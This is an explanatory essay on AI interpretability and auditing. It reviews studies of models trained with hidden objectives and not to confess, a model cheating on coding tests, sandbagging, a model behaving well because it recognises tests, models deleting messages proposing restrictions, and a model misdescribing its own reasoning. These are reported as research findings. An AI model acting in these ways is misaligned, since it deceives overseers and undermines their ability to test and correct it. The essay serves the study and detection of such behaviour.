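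When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered it to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they removed some of the stronger reasons. Testing one reason at a time can therefore miss a cause, just as disabling one of two redundant units can leave a network's output unchanged.

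The rate also depended on the recipient. It was 88% for an email to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the model's behaviour had been aimed only at stopping the surveillance, it would presumably have told the regulator more often. Its stated reasons were a poor guide to what drove its behaviour, because it cited many at once and the one it cited most did not have the largest effect.

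Aditya and Gerson consider such edits by far their most effective way to test a hypothesis, but warn that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed. For example, removing the ethical content may also make the email look less risky for investors. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) adds that if a test contains conflicting instructions or unintended hints, investigators will often find those instead of the model's motives.

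Some questions about a model's motives are also about what it represents when it acts. *Model Incrimination* (2026) studied shortcuts taken by the model Kimi K2 Thinking and attributed them to a general tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. The investigators found no sign that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but confounding factors limited their confidence. Internal evidence could help if researchers could identify a representation of the user's wishes and show that it affected the shortcut.

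### Searching for hidden behavior

In the cases above, investigators already knew which behavior they wanted to explain, but an auditor may have to find the behavior first. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how developers score models. They asked four teams to discover the objective, and three succeeded. The teams had different access to the model, but they also had different members and tried different things, so four results can't show how much the access contributed.

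*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half of them.

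The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if at least one guess was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools let it prompt the target in new ways: supplying the first words of the target's answer, having it continue raw text, or having it write the user's next message. By themselves, these tools made almost no difference. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, they became the three best tools in the study, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%.

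Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering a model's activations towards honesty did harm overall because the steered models produced false confessions, which wasted the auditor's time.

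Individual cases were more mixed. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. On its easiest version, the auditor found the behavior in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about regulation. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior.

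Internal tools sometimes found the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of competition problems, but the auditor, Haiku 4.5, asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have followed up the clue, so these success rates partly measure the auditor's skill.

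The benchmark also tests whether an auditor can find a behavior, not whether the auditor can explain it. Each correct answer was the name of a behavior, which by definition a suitable prompt can bring out, and internal evidence served only as a hint about what to try. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether internal evidence helps explain a behavior that an auditor has already found.

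Behaviour may not be enough when a model conceals an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A wrong answer may look the same whether the model can't solve the problem or is pretending it can't.

"Black-box" access can also mean more than an ordinary customer gets. The three most successful tools all controlled the text around the model's answer in ways a normal chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor may therefore have to negotiate for access even without asking for the weights.

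### Did the model know it was a test?

A model may behave well during a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests.

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations. Researchers can find one by comparing contrasting prompts, then add or subtract it while the model runs. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases, up from 0%. The original score had therefore depended partly on something other than a general tendency to behave well.

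This would have been hard to learn from prompts alone. Testers can make a scenario more realistic, but they can't be sure that it looks real to the model. By intervening on the model's internals, they can keep the scenario fixed and change how the model responds to the scenario's artificiality.

But steering can have side effects, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. To find out whether steering itself causes misbehavior, researchers need to compare it with changes of the same size in unrelated directions. The 8% figure also doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness and may have affected other things.

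Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Aditya and Gerson compared runs in which Kimi K2.5 wrote this with runs in which it didn't, and found nearly identical rates of whistleblowing. They distinguish noticing that a scenario is artificial from working out what the test measures, since a model needs the second to know how to pass. Their comparison is informative and easy to run, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and they would have counted those runs as unaware.

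### Should researchers try to explain whole systems?

Steering Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness required one direction in its activations and no general account of how the model works. But in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) think that applying separate methods to separate questions leaves people with unconnected facts, and that safety requires knowing how a system's parts work together. They therefore want researchers to study large networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking functions down, locating them and testing hypotheses with several kinds of evidence.

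One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heatmap could mark the label as important, but it wouldn't explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers later found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. This finding also suggests that other labels will have the same effect, though people could discover that by testing more labels, without looking inside the model.

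Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The group traced how about 50,000 parameters in its first five layers detect curves. Simple line detectors feed into detectors for longer lines and slight curves, which combine into curve detectors. The group then set the weights of a new network by hand according to this description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This test is unusually demanding because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. But curve detection is a small part of one image classifier, and explaining a whole system would take much more work.

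Kästner and Crook accept that studying mechanisms is slow and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high. They answer the objection that models have too many parameters by saying that researchers look for patterns, which involve many parameters at once and often recur. They answer the objection that nobody understands the brain either by saying that researchers know every weight of a network and can carry out any experiment on it. They also see an advantage in the slowness, because requiring some mechanistic understanding before deployment would give democratic institutions time to react.

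Hendrycks and Hiscott take the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress a model's weights, which can fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they argue, a far smaller model would probably have done the job.

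This argument, like Rudin's, applies to explanations of everything a model does, but a few sentences can describe curve detection without replacing InceptionV1. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones, so a short summary of the model's mechanisms or its behaviour may leave out what matters most for safety.

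Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of research into mechanisms. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those units did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They also count the failures of saliency maps, but those maps cite pixels and don't describe a mechanism.

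As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many units and changes them, for example to make the model more honest. This method also requires the model's weights, and its explanations cite internal variables. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research reduces a system to its smallest parts, and they don't believe that a network has one true level of description. Most of the dispute is therefore about how finely to describe a model's internals rather than whether to study them.

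### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and in December it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, looks for a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The shutdown study was one of its examples of this approach. Reading Gemini's reasoning and editing its prompt took little effort, and the team stopped there because these methods had worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this approach "pragmatic" and contrasts it with an "ambitious" one that aims for a complete causal understanding of a model's computation.

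The team had concluded that it was easy to make progress on the wrong measure. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful. On practical tasks, they often did worse than simpler methods, though they were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

Some critics object that important discoveries rarely come from plans with a foreseeable benefit. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted what people would do with their theories. Others think the field should have abandoned reverse-engineering years earlier. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do, because they enjoy it.

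The audit results support the team's rule of trying simple methods first, since simple black-box tools beat more elaborate internal ones. But the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers supports the team's critics. That work didn't start from a safety problem, yet it showed that the model gave a false explanation of its own arithmetic, which would have been hard to detect by editing prompts. The rule works well for answering questions people already have, but less well for finding questions they should have asked.

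### Behavior across many settings

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) examine claims that a language model has something like beliefs or intentions. Researchers often support such claims by matching internal features or circuits to everyday psychological categories, an approach Friedman and Duede consider too fragile. They would instead use severe tests of whether the model behaves as one would expect if it had the belief or intention, across many realistic settings, with mechanistic tools as part of the investigation.

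A severe test is one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Kästner and Crook use the same standard to defend mechanistic research, with the hand-built curve detector as their example. Naming a feature only from the texts that activate it doesn't meet the standard, and neither does inferring a model's motives from one prompt.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows what behavioural research can achieve at scale. It covers more than 600,000 test runs on 23 models in 11 artificial environments. The researchers independently switched 12 factors on and off and measured how often a model did something its operators wouldn't want, such as deleting messages that proposed to restrict it. Six factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as whether humans were monitoring it.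 The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave well.

Strategic factors accounted for about half of the changes in behavior, although this share depends on which factors the researchers chose to include. A conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators multiplied the odds of unwanted behavior by roughly 1.5. An increase of that size would raise the rate of unwanted behavior from 10% of runs to about 14%, or from 50% to 60%. More capable models seemed more sensitive to these conflicts.

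One prompt can't support conclusions this general, but UK AISI says it has less evidence about why the factors have these effects. A conflict might lead a model to act on its own goals, or it might just draw the model's attention to the option of deleting messages. These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations, so researchers could test a situation where the predictions differ, or look for internal states that distinguish the two.

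Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between behavioral and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. Researchers need to observe a behavior before they can look for its mechanism, and when they change an activation, they judge the result by what the model then does. Behavior, especially failures, can also narrow down the possible mechanisms. For example, a careful study of Haiku's addition errors could have cast doubt on the idea that it uses the school method before anyone looked at a circuit.

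The cases in this section support that view. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 changed an internal state and then counted how often the model misbehaved, and the auditor that used an autoencoder still had to question its target. But the two kinds of evidence require different amounts of time and access, so people who are short of either must decide which to seek first.

| Question | Evidence to look for | Main difficulty |
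|---|---|---|
| Would a different application have succeeded? | The model's output for that application | The answer covers only one case |
| Which of several suspected causes led to this action? | Prompt edits that separate the causes, alone and in combination | An edit may change more than intended |
| How does behavior vary with the situation? | Many runs in varied, realistic settings | Rare triggers may not come up |
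| Does the model have an unknown bad habit? | Varied prompts first, with internal evidence as a source of hints | The investigator has to think of the right hypothesis |
| Did the model recognise a test without writing so? | An internal sign of recognition, and the effect of removing it | The intervention may have side effects |
| By what steps did the model reach its answer? | Internal variables, with interventions that test their roles | Several accounts may fit |
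| Which part should an engineer change to repair a fault? | Internal interventions, followed by tests of other behavior | Other parts may compensate |
| Is there something the model will never do? | A complete account of the mechanism for all permitted inputs | Nobody has one for a large language model |
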